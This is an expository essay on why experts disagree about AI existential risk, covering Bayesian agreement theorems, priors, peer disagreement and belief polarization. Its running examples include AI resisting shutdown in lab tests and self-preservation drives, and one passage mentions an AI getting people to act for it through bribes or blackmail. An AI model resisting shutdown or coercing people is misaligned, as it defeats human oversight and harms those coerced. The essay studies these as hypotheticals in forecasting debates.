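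Pooling lowers Ann's probability by about 33 percentage points and raises Bob's by only a quarter of a point. Someone who saw only these changes might think Bob hadn't listened, but he doubled his odds, which is the correct response to one head. The skeptics' tiny change in 2023 could be misread in the same way.

Ann and Bob could settle their disagreement about the coin by tossing it more. Once heads led tails by 20, even the Bob who started at 1% would be above 99.9%. But nobody can run the next century many times to see how often AI causes a catastrophe.

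A stated credence also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. One tosses three heads and a tail and gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss, but a single head would have led to the same figure. A listener who doesn't know how many tosses the speaker saw can't tell how far to update. Similarly, when an AI researcher gives a 20% risk of catastrophe, a listener can't tell from the number whether it is based on a decade of work or on one essay.

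People with different priors may also need to talk far more to reach agreement. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) covers the case where a group must first arrive at a common prior, and its upper limit on the number of messages includes a term that grows with the number of possible states of the world. Aaronson's limit for people who already share a prior has no such term.

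### Whether rational people can have different priors

The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann built his theorem on that assumption, but he conceded that the theorem might count as evidence against it, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities. He didn't think this settled the question, since those people might still suspect each other of systematic errors.

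The economist Stephen Morris (1995) asked why economists accept that people have personal preferences but hardly use the idea of personal probabilities. Hanson answers in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that calling an event unlikely is different from caring little about its outcome, and that people can't vary their probabilities as freely as their preferences.

Hanson's main argument is about where priors come from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, gives each person a "pre-prior", which is what that person would believe about the world, and about who will get which prior, before knowing the result. He then requires a person's prior to match what the pre-prior yields after an update on the priors that everyone in fact received. For person i and event E, the condition is

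qᵢ(E | p₁, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E)

where qᵢ is the pre-prior and p₁ to p_N are the priors of all N people.

The condition has a strong consequence. Hanson describes two astronomers who have the same data and disagree about whether the universe is finite. To satisfy the condition, neither can believe that nature was equally likely to have switched their priors whether the universe is finite or infinite. Each must believe that his own prior would have favored a finite universe only in situations where one really was more likely, and that the other's prior carries no further information. Ordinary genetics doesn't support these beliefs, because if optimism has a genetic basis, siblings inherit it at random, in a way unrelated to cosmology.

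Two AI experts might read the same papers and attribute their remaining disagreement to temperament. One has always been cheerful and the other anxious. Their genes and upbringing would have made them that way whether or not AI was dangerous, so under Hanson's condition neither may keep a prior that depends on this difference in temperament.

Abram Demski's LessWrong post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* (2018) discusses an objection from Wei Dai, in which a programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will expect coins to land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. To meet Hanson's condition as stated, the robot would have to treat that one flip as good evidence about every other coin. Demski reads Hanson as meaning that the robot should correct its prior once it learns how that prior was set, but Hanson does not explain what the new prior should be. Hanson replied under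 the post that he was proposing one constraint on rationality, and that a complete recipe is too hard a problem to solve all at once.

Demski also feels that something is wrong with a robot that learns all this and keeps its prior, but doubts that an argument about pre-priors can bind someone who never had one. A reader objected that if everyone sets their priors by rolling dice, moving to the average is no improvement, because the average of many arbitrary numbers is arbitrary too. Demski also contrasts Hanson with Yudkowsky, who thinks that no belief rests on an endless chain of unbiased steps, so finding bias in the origin of a belief isn't enough reason to give it up.

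After showing that neither communication nor computation was the main obstacle to agreement, Aaronson concluded in *The Complexity of Agreement* that the mistake was assuming that people share a common prior. Five-year-olds at Sunday school, he wrote, are not updating a prior over all possible religions, and having different priors is part of what makes two people different. But he did not think every prior was therefore rational. By 2015 he was telling students to ask themselves whether they would still defend an opinion if they had been born as someone else.

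Hanson's argument works best against differences that are plainly accidental. Much of what separates AI experts is harder to classify. Someone who has seen several waves of excitement about AI fade has learned something from them, but may also have become more doubtful than the evidence warrants. Only the excess doubt is arbitrary, and Hanson's condition provides no way to measure it.

### When to discount the other side

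Two people with the same prior can disagree if they are not certain of each other's rationality, even if both are in fact rational. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Harvey Lederman constructs cases in which two people share a prior, update correctly and have common knowledge of each other's credences, yet those credences differ. This can happen if they lack common knowledge of which prior they share, or of how the other updates.

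But a small suspicion can explain only a small gap. Cowen and Hanson point out that a rational person's estimate is a weighted average of what it would be if the other side were trustworthy and what it would be if not. Suppose a skeptic would accept a credence of 20% if the concerned experts were reasoning well. To stay at 0.12%, the skeptic must put the chance that they are reasoning well at no more than 0.6%. Most of the skeptics in 2023 were satisfied with their opponents, so few can have thought that badly of them. They more likely regarded the concerned participants as competent people who started from the wrong assumptions, which makes the disagreement about priors again.

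Cowen and Hanson suspect that most people's priors favor themselves. They cite surveys in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and almost half of a group of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field. Because people readily criticize such self-flattery in others, Cowen and Hanson call most disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break the standards they hold others to, usually without noticing. Their evidence is informal, and they concede that some of their observations about how people argue may be wrong. But their charge makes it harder to dismiss the other camp as biased, because that camp can usually make the same accusation.

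Critics of the skeptics first explain their skepticism by careers and money. According to GZERO Media, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, worries that commercial incentives may lead executives like LeCun to play down the risk and overstate how well industry can contain it. He also notes that most academic labs work on making AI more powerful. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, add reasons unrelated to money. Computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the possible harms of their work, and the association with science fiction put some academics off the subject of existential risk.

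Bengio has also described how hard it was to change his own mind. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT in late 2022 and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust, intellectually and emotionally, to how soon AI might surpass people. He found it very hard to accept that work he had believed would be great for humanity might be catastrophic. His *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) connects that struggle with the question of how leading researchers who are generally rational and share the same humanist values can disagree so strongly, and calls for more humility.

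His account carries some weight because he had spent his career on AI and so had a strong interest in continuing to think it was safe. But he is one person, and he is explaining his old view after giving it up, when it is easy to put that view down to reluctance and overlook reasons he may also have had. A skeptic could also argue that a visceral reaction to a chatbot is no more reliable than pride in one's work as a guide to the next century.

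Skeptics can make a similar charge against concerned experts. Safety researchers are self-selected, and they spend their days with others who made the same choice. They also have careers to protect, and their grants depend on funders taking the danger seriously. If a hundred of them share a view because they read the same few essays, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgments.

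In Bayesian terms, a charge of bias affects the likelihood ratio of what a person says. If an executive would call AI safe whether or not it was, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. The same is true of a researcher who would call AI dangerous regardless. Most people are only partly biased, so their opinions deserve some weight, but less than a neutral observer's. Someone who discounts both camps heavily has no reason to favor either and has to rely on the arguments.

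On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to assess the arguments on both sides first and to treat any explanation of why experts disagree as an afterthought. This rule is useful because it discourages readers from dismissing people for their motives. But readers also have interests and friends, which can affect how they judge the arguments.

Cowen and Hanson suggest that people look for outward signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, emotional arousal or an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, and disagree only with those who show more of these signs than they themselves do. They also recognize that a person who wants to justify a disagreement can choose whichever signs count against the opponent. For example, a skeptic about AI risk will notice a worried expert's emotion, while that expert will notice the skeptic's stock options. A fairer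 test would fix the list of signs before anyone knew which side it would count against.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have studied the same problem without assuming that anyone is a perfect Bayesian. They call two people peers on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at thinking it through. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own answer and take the other's about as seriously.

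Philosophers call this conciliation. Adam Elga defends a strong form of it, in which peers give each other's opinions the same weight as their own. Before doing the sum, each friend would have said that if they disagreed, each was equally likely to be right. The disagreement by itself gives neither a reason to change that assessment. A conciliator would also treat a respected opponent's later change of mind as a reason to reconsider.

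Thomas Kelly argues that a person may sometimes keep a belief despite disagreement. If one friend added correctly and the other made a slip, the figures on the bill support the first friend's answer, and a rule that both must lose the same amount of confidence ignores this. His opponents reply that the friend who made the slip feels just as sure of having added correctly. Many able philosophers reject conciliation, so its supporters seem obliged to become less confident in it.

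Part of the dispute depends on whether a body of evidence supports only one fully rational opinion. According to the Uniqueness Thesis, it does. In Bayesian terms, this means there is only one rational prior. Lederman, who defends the thesis, admits that scientists who have debated each other for decades, or jurors at the end of a long trial, often disagree without seeming irrational. Someone who rejects the thesis can think that 0.12% and 20% are both reasonable responses to the same evidence, in which case the disagreement would not be a sign that either side had made a mistake.

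It is not obvious what conciliation would mean for AI risk. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives odds equivalent to about 1.7%. The first method requires a far larger concession from the skeptics, and the second requires a larger one from the concerned group. Cowen and Hanson observe that people can disagree about which middle is best, so two sides willing to compromise could still disagree. Scott Alexander made a partial concession by lowering his estimate after the 2022 tournament, but he had no formula for how far to lower it.

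The two camps may not accept each other as peers either. Elga notes that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so neither side has a neutral way to judge the other's reliability. Skeptics and concerned experts likewise disagree about how fast technology spreads and how far to trust theoretical arguments. In the tournament, forecasting records did not give them a neutral way to judge each other either.

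People can also conciliate in their actions without changing their beliefs. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recognize that disagreements often persist after everyone has had a thorough briefing and a chance to deliberate. They consider cases where any one member of a group can go ahead alone, so the most optimistic member decides for all. In such cases they recommend that people become less willing to act on their own judgment when others disagree. One of their methods is to defer to the group even while thinking it mistaken.

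### Disagreement without shared ground

The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in 1985 that argument cannot settle every dispute, even between reasonable people. Ordinary argument works because both sides share background beliefs and methods for settling questions. The friends with the restaurant bill, for example, can check the sum again. In what Fogelin called a deep disagreement, the two sides disagree about the background itself, and each side's reasons count as reasons only for people who already accept its beliefs and methods. He gave abortion and affirmative action as examples. People can still change their minds about such things, but he thought something other than rational argument would have to change them.

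Andrew Lugg replied that people need not start with shared ground to settle a dispute. They often build it as they talk, by setting the main question aside and finding a smaller one they can investigate together. Richard Feldman pointed out that arguments can have a rational outcome without persuading either side, because both can conclude that the evidence is inconclusive and suspend judgment. This works better for yes-or-no questions than for probabilities. It's hard to say what credence in an AI catastrophe would count as suspending judgment, since 50% would be an alarming forecast.

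The dispute about AI risk is only partly deep in Fogelin's sense. The participants in 2023 accepted the same rules of probability and the same definition of catastrophe, and, as Lugg recommends, they looked for smaller questions that events could settle. But they also disagreed about how far to trust theory, and more theory can't resolve that. Real examples might, if both sides interpreted them the same way.

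## How background assumptions protect one another from evidence

Suppose an AI system resists shutdown in a laboratory test. One expert takes this as an early sign of catastrophe, and another thinks the researchers staged a situation that would never arise in practice. Even if they agree about every detail of the test, they disagree about an auxiliary assumption, a background belief that a person needs to connect evidence to the disputed claim. People hold many such assumptions, and some support each other, so a person can lose an argument about one and keep almost the same credence in the claim.

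### Who gets the blame for a failed prediction

After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers noticed that the planet did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept Newton's theory but dropped the assumption that no other large body was pulling on Uranus, and showed that an unknown planet would explain the irregularities. A year later astronomers saw the planet, now called Neptune, through a telescope.

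The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis alone, because it yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions. When a prediction fails, at least one member of the group is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all beliefs, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. Imre Lakatos used it to explain why scientists sometimes keep a theory for centuries despite contrary evidence. They keep its central claims, which he called the "hard core", and give up some of the surrounding assumptions, which he called the "protective belt".

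Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that people can protect a belief in this way without any wishful thinking, because Bayes' rule divides the blame among the assumptions. In the simplest case, a theory h and an auxiliary assumption a together rule out an observation d, and d has no other bearing on either. Anyone who then observes d should update to

P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

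where P(a | h) is the credence in the assumption if the theory is true. Suppose a scientist gives the theory 90% and the assumption 50%, and regards them as independent. After the failed prediction, the theory drops only to 82%, while the assumption drops to 9%. If the scientist had started with 50% for the theory and 90% for the assumption, the theory would have dropped to 9%. The belief with less support takes most of the blame.

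A theory can survive like this only if some other explanation fits the conflicting observation well. Gershman cites evidence that people readily look for such explanations. In one experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than that the cause was unreliable.

### Two readers of the same laboratory report

The same reasoning applies to AI. Let H be the claim that advanced AI tends to escape human control, and let A be the assumption that staged laboratory tests show how AI behaves in the world. Suppose a laboratory reports that an AI resisted shutdown. When A is true, the probability of such a report is 90% if H is true and 10% if H is false. When A is false, the result depends on how the researchers set up the test, so the probability is 60% whether or not H is true.

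A concerned reader gives H a credence of 30% and A 80%. A skeptical reader gives H 1% and A 10%. Both regard H and A as independent before they see the report.

| | Concerned reader | Skeptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| H before the report | 30% | 1% |
| A before the report | 80% | 10% |
| Probability of the report if H is true | 84% | 63% |
| Probability of the report if H is false | 20% | 55% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.2 | 1.15 |
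| H after the report | 64% | 1.1% |
| A after the report | 69% | 2% |

The concerned reader sees an 80% chance that the test is informative and a 20% chance that it isn't, so their 84% is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6. The other probabilities come from the same kind of sum. The readers agree about what the report would mean if laboratory tests were informative and what it would mean if they weren't, but their likelihood ratios are still very different.

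The gap between them on H grows from 29 percentage points to 63. The ratio between their odds also grows, from 42 to 156, whereas it would have stayed the same if they had agreed on the likelihood ratio.

The skeptical reader has mostly blamed the test. If the AI had shut down quietly, the same reader would have trusted laboratory tests more, and A would have risen from 10% to 20%. People apply the same apparent double standard to kitchen scales. If the scales show ten kilograms for a letter, they conclude that the scales are broken, but if the scales show 20 grams, they trust them a little more.

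Now suppose a colleague persuades the skeptical reader, before the report comes out, that laboratory tests are good evidence. The reader's probability for A rises from 10% to 80%, matching the concerned reader's. The report then raises the probability of H from 1% to only 4%. It also lowers the probability of A to 42%, undoing about half of the earlier increase, because the reader still finds H very unlikely and takes the surprising result as a sign of a bad test.

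Persuading the reader about H alone works little better. If a theoretical argument raises the reader's credence in H to 30% but leaves A at 10%, the report then raises H only to 33%. The reader reaches the concerned reader's 64% only by starting with both of the concerned reader's credences.

Enough evidence does eventually overcome this protection. About six in ten tests should show resistance if the tests are uninformative, and nine in ten should if they are informative and H is true, so a long enough run can distinguish the two cases. If the tests are independent and all show resistance, the skeptical reader's credence in A falls to a low of 0.4% after the third report and then recovers, and credence in H passes 50% at the seventeenth. But seventeen tests of similar models with similar set-ups are far from independent, and a skeptic could reasonably count them as only a few.

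### What real participants expected from such reports

Both readers in the example picture the same event, but real experts may not. Rosenberg and colleagues consider a forecasting question such as whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system that defies powerful governments, while someone who doubts it may imagine a trivial incident that only technically counts. Each would honestly say how the event would affect their estimate, but they would have different events in mind.

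One question in the 2023 collaboration asked participants to suppose that by 2030 there were at least four peer-reviewed examples, in different domains, of AI models showing instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek intermediate ends such as self-preservation. The concerned group's median probability for this was 65%, and the skeptics' was 14%. Yet the median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate of existential catastrophe even if this happened. One concerned participant, under the alias Ume, thought such behavior was not very difficult to demonstrate, so the finding would not be alarming. Gus, a skeptic, thought people would respond with precautions, because the finding would just mean that they wouldn't trust AI to act on its own.

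These forecasts took about ten minutes each, and one participant complained that everything depended on who judged the examples, so the wording may explain part of the result. But a skeptic called James gave a fuller answer to a different question, about evidence that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. He saw several reasons why this need not lead to disaster: the abilities might be barely present, the AI might never use them outside a test, it might not harm people, it might be unable to improve itself, and people would probably respond with better safeguards. Refuting one of these reasons would leave the others. James was the only skeptic who thought these abilities were unlikely to be very dangerous, so his answer shows how such a defense works, but not how common it is.

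### When the same evidence drives people apart

In the worked example, both readers became more confident in H, though by very different amounts. People with opposing views can also move in opposite directions, each becoming more confident in their own view after seeing the same evidence. Psychologists call this belief polarization. In a famous 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one that found it deterred crime and one that found it didn't. Afterwards each side was surer of its original view. Many psychologists regarded this as plainly irrational.

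*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people with different background assumptions can reason correctly from the same evidence to opposite conclusions. Its simplest example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger.

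They also show that if two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and nothing else affects the evidence, they must update in the same direction, whatever their priors. The two people can move apart only if a third factor affects the evidence other than through the hypothesis, and they have different beliefs about that factor. In the chess game, the factor is who plays white. Networks of beliefs that allow people to move apart also allow them to converge from other starting beliefs, so anyone who accepts convergence as rational in such cases has to accept divergence too.

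The death penalty experiment might have worked similarly. Suppose participants believed that most researchers disagreed with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect. A supporter would then put little weight on the study that found no deterrent effect, since a biased researcher would have reported that anyway. The study that found a deterrent effect would count for more, because its author had presumably expected the opposite. An opponent would reason the same way in reverse. Jern and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but it does not show what the participants were thinking.

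*Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2009) reports simulations in which polarization was fairly common among the Bayesian models considered. *Rational Irrationality* (2016) applies the same kind of model to public disagreement about climate change.

Participants in the 2023 collaboration interpreted the same hypothetical event in opposite ways. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to suppose that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some argued that such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI well enough to profit from it. Others argued that AI with so much economic power would soon be dangerous. Both views had supporters among the skeptics and among the concerned.

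### The assumptions that separated the two groups

The two groups did differ in broader assumptions, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe as differences in worldview. Skeptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly. People take years to adopt new technology, and old technology often lasts longer than expected. Concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species. On most continents, many large mammals died out when humans arrived, and people could be in the same position once AI is much more capable than humans. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But skeptics thought it extraordinary that AI would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it extraordinary that people would go on living safely beside something smarter.

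They also differed on how far to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. Skeptics doubted that such arguments help much in forecasting a complicated world. Blake, a skeptic, said on a call that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory is well grounded in something like mathematics. Concerned participants replied that past cases are a poor guide to something without precedent, so theory is the best guide available. Each group could see the weakness in its own method. Concerned participants knew that many people had wrongly predicted upheavals from new technology, and skeptics knew that no past case matches AI perfectly and that major changes sometimes come quickly.

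The assumptions that AI will change slowly and that theory is unreliable support each other. If change is slow, dangerous behavior will probably show up while AI is still weak enough to control, so there is little need to rely on theory in advance. If theory is unreliable, there is little reason to accept the theoretical arguments that change will be fast. A concerned participant's assumptions can support each other in the same way. If AI may improve suddenly, people can't wait for clear examples of danger and have to rely on theory, and theory suggests that AI may improve suddenly. Arguing against one assumption therefore leaves the other in place to support it.

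The groups also calculated risk differently because they disagreed about whether extinction or survival requires many things to happen. The skeptics listed steps to extinction and multiplied their probabilities, an approach that Teshi, a concerned participant, called "default-success". The concerned group did the same with steps to survival, which was called "default-failure". Three skeptics named this difference as their main disagreement with the concerned group.

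An estimate of extinction risk can depend more on which list of steps a person starts with than on the probability given to any step. Suppose there are five steps, each with a 50% chance given the steps before it. The risk is 3% if all five are necessary for extinction, but 97% if all five are necessary for survival. A skeptic who becomes certain of one of the five steps to extinction raises the estimate only from 3% to 6%. To reach 20% without becoming certain of any, the skeptic would have to raise all five to about 72%. Neither list is obviously right. A person who multiplies probabilities for separate steps may forget that one development, such as very capable AI, can make several later steps more likely.

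### Agreement on one forecast and 405 years on another

The two groups already agreed that AI would probably become very capable, so the skeptics didn't need persuading of that. The skeptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%.

They disagreed about what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics said it would never happen. Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad, so these dates aren't forecasts of catastrophe.

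Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting the change to take so long. The last few percent of tasks might be very important and hard to automate, as the makers of self-driving cars have found. AI might run short of useful training data, or lag behind in the physical abilities it would need to gain control of resources. Society might also choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The skeptics' median probability of such limited use by 2100 was about 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Concerned participants had answers to some of these points. One thought an AI without robots could still get people to act for it, through bribes or blackmail. A skeptic who accepted that answer would still have had the other reasons to expect slow change.

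Even the choice of whom to trust is an auxiliary assumption. Participants considered what they would think if at least three of five well-known researchers on AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) had halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned group's median fell to 6%, while the median skeptic would not have changed their estimate. Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Superforecasters would have swayed the skeptics more. The skeptics' median rose from 0.1% to 1% if the typical superforecaster from the 2022 tournament had come to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Most participants probably expected the people they trusted to change their minds only for good reasons, and didn't mean that they would simply copy them.

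Rosenberg and colleagues don't know where these differences come from, but they suggest a mixture of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality and social incentives. With 11 people on each side, some of the pattern may also reflect who happened to take part.

### Design or emergence, tool or agent

The same division appears among people who never took part in a forecasting project. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted December 2025) uses large language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026 and divide each argument into premises, including unstated ones that the argument needs. The paper then compares optimists and pessimists about existential risk to find the root of each disagreement, meaning a difference that would remain even if the pair settled all their others.

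| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is already true | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest were about definitions. The guests talked most about facts, but they disagreed more about causes and the future. Relatively few of their disagreements were about values.

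Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun and Yampolskiy, who are near opposite ends of the range of expert views on AI risk. They found that both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and he expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as filters block spam. This history does not reassure Yampolskiy, because nobody gets a second chance after extinction. Past countermeasures support LeCun's conclusion only if we also assume that people can recover from the first failures.

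In the models' analysis, the two men disagreed on seven points, and four of those disagreements depended on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Settling that question would settle all four. So someone who wants to change several beliefs can sometimes find the one the others depend on and argue only about that. In this case, though, that belief is a forecast that neither man can check yet.

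Across the podcast, Koçak and colleagues summarize the debate on existential risk as a disagreement over whether AI's behavior is designed or emergent. Optimists tend to see AI as a product whose makers can foresee and control what it does, and some add that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave living things. Pessimists see a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw. If an AI resisted shutdown, optimists would see a fault to fix, while pessimists would see a symptom of a problem that could return in another form.

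Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted chains of reasoning. But it is harder to find where two people disagree when they never spoke to each other, because a conversation might have cleared up some of their differences. What people say on a podcast may also not be what convinced them.

Field's survey of 111 AI experts found a similar split between people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own tended to think that people can always turn off a badly behaved system and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who expected self-preservation drives to emerge tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. These are correlations between answers, so not every expert necessarily belongs in one group or the other.

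Field also tested whether a short reading would change these views. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of the near future. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not enough to show that the readings had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, and a reading of less than five minutes is a weak test of persuasion.

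In written comments, one respondent complained that a passage naively extended the trend on a graph, and another that it offered no evidence, only dramatic storytelling. Both rejected the kind of argument they had been given, so more arguments of that kind would probably not have persuaded them.

### Whether skeptics simply don't know the arguments

A simpler explanation is that many skeptics have never heard the case for concern. Field's survey gives this some support, since unfamiliarity with instrumental convergence was common, though less extreme than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, only 21% of experts had heard of the idea. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and others knew a little about it or had at least heard the name.

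Of those more familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of those less familiar. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of those more familiar with it, 15% thought people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar. However, each of the more familiar groups had only about two dozen people.

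Respondents could also hold the idea without knowing the term. Of all respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Both sides had gaps in their knowledge, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

Lack of information probably explains some doubt among machine-learning researchers who have never looked into AI risk. The skeptics of 2023 are the best evidence that it doesn't explain all doubt, since they had studied the case for concern and could summarize it well, but still gave low estimates of the risk. Several thought the theory of instrumental convergence showed that dangerous behavior was possible, but not that it was likely.

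### When protecting a belief is reasonable

Le Verrier later tried to repeat his success with Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, so he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun. He believed in Vulcan until he died, and many astronomers reported seeing it, but Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it. Le Verrier had used the same reasoning for both planets, and his success with Neptune was a reason to expect that Vulcan existed too. So we can't tell whether a new assumption is a good one just from the fact that someone used it to rescue a belief.

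In Gershman's Bayesian account, the quality of a rescue depends only on how plausible the new assumption was beforehand and how well it explains the evidence, so there is no sharp line between good and bad rescues. Lakatos also required the change to lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be correct. The Neptune hypothesis met this standard because astronomers could look for the planet. Physicists who believed that light travels through an invisible ether did worse. When an experiment failed to detect the ether, two of them proposed that it had electrical effects of exactly the right size to prevent its detection. The philosopher Karl Popper complained that this merely restored agreement between theory and experiment.

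A skeptic who dismisses a shutdown test as artificial can meet Lakatos's standard by saying what a realistic test would look like and what it should find. A concerned expert who dismisses good behavior in tests has the same duty. In 2023, a concerned participant called Stella argued that a system trained on human data might copy human behavior in familiar situations and behave quite differently in new ones. If so, good behavior in familiar tests is weak evidence of safety. This assumption is reasonable if it leads people to test AI in unfamiliar situations and to worry less when it behaves well there. But it becomes an evasion if the concerned expert would answer any good result by saying the situations weren't unfamiliar enough.

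People who protect one belief by changing another must accept the other consequences of that change. The skeptical reader in the worked example kept a low credence in H by cutting their credence in A to 2%, so laboratory tests that go well should no longer reassure them much. If the next AI shuts down without trouble, their credence in H should fall only from 1.1% to 1.0%. A skeptic who dismisses worrying tests as artificial but cites reassuring ones as proof of safety is using two different credences in A.

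Bayesian reasoning also limits what people can expect of their own future opinions. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst writes that "your prior beliefs must match your best estimate of your later beliefs". Before the shutdown test, the concerned reader thinks there is a 39% chance of a report of resistance, which would raise their probability for H to 64%, and a 61% chance of a quiet shutdown, which would lower it to 8%. The weighted average is 30%, which matches the reader's starting probability. Someone who knows in advance that either result will make them more worried, or that either will make them less worried, breaks this rule.

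The same rule makes much real-life polarization hard to defend. People join social and professional groups and can often predict how their opinions will shift as a result. A researcher who joins an AI safety organization might expect to be more worried about AI in a year, while one who joins a company that sells AI might expect to be less worried. By the standard rule, they should make the expected change now if they trust it and resist it later if they don't. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable polarization can be rational, but only if one gives up the standard Bayesian assumptions. On that view, the differing background beliefs that Jern and colleagues describe can't justify predictable polarization alone.

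People may also not be even approximately Bayesian. Mandelbaum, a philosopher at the City University of New York, argues that people acquire and change beliefs in ways that serve to maintain a "psychological immune system", which protects their sense of themselves. An expert's refusal to update could then look exactly like the skeptical reader's in the worked example but have a different cause. One way to tell the two causes apart is to ask the expert, before a test, how much they trust it and how each result would change their estimate. The arithmetic in the example doesn't account for an expert who trusted the test beforehand but rejects it completely after an unwelcome result, since even the skeptic who began with 80% trust in laboratory tests still had 42% afterwards.

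## Long conversations between specialists who stayed apart

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), joined the field around 2014 hoping that people who disagreed about AI could settle things if they sat in a room for long enough. After years of trying, he estimated in 2023 that he had spent about 100 hours seeking agreement with Paul Christiano, 40 with Daniel Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead, 20 with Holden Karnofsky and 15 with Tom Davidson. All but Christiano were at Open Philanthropy. These figures are guesses that include reading and writing as well as talking, and the true number for Christiano could be anywhere from 50 to 200.

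Soares and Christiano did not come much closer to agreeing. Soares regards Christiano as one of the most impressive researchers in the field, and Christiano had worked with Soares's colleagues and tried hard to understand them. Soares reasoned that if the two of them couldn't agree, another hour with someone who knew less about his views would achieve even less. Since about 2017 he has mostly stopped trying to persuade established researchers who have disagreed with him for years. He thinks Christiano should seriously consider treating him the same way.

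Soares still thinks arguments are useful, but not for persuading a chosen opponent. People regularly tell him he convinced them of some central claim about AI, but they rarely started as far from him as Christiano did, and he can't recall ever convincing such a person on purpose. More often, someone he hadn't had in mind tells him a blog post was compelling. An argument written for one opponent might therefore persuade bystanders but not the opponent. He admits he is exaggerating a little, since people with entrenched views do shift slightly when they talk to each other, and those shifts can add up.

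### Intuitions that are hard to explain

All these people had read much of the same material and used the same technical terms, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain much of their disagreement. Jan Kulveit's *Limits to Legibility* (2022) offers another explanation, based on AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go. One part of AlphaGo searches through possible sequences of moves, which anyone can inspect. The other part is a neural network that rates how promising a position is. Its ratings depend on a huge number of earlier games and are extremely difficult to trace back to particular ones. A record of the search would therefore leave out the most important part of AlphaGo's reasoning. Kulveit thinks human mastery of a subject often consists of the same kind of trained judgment.

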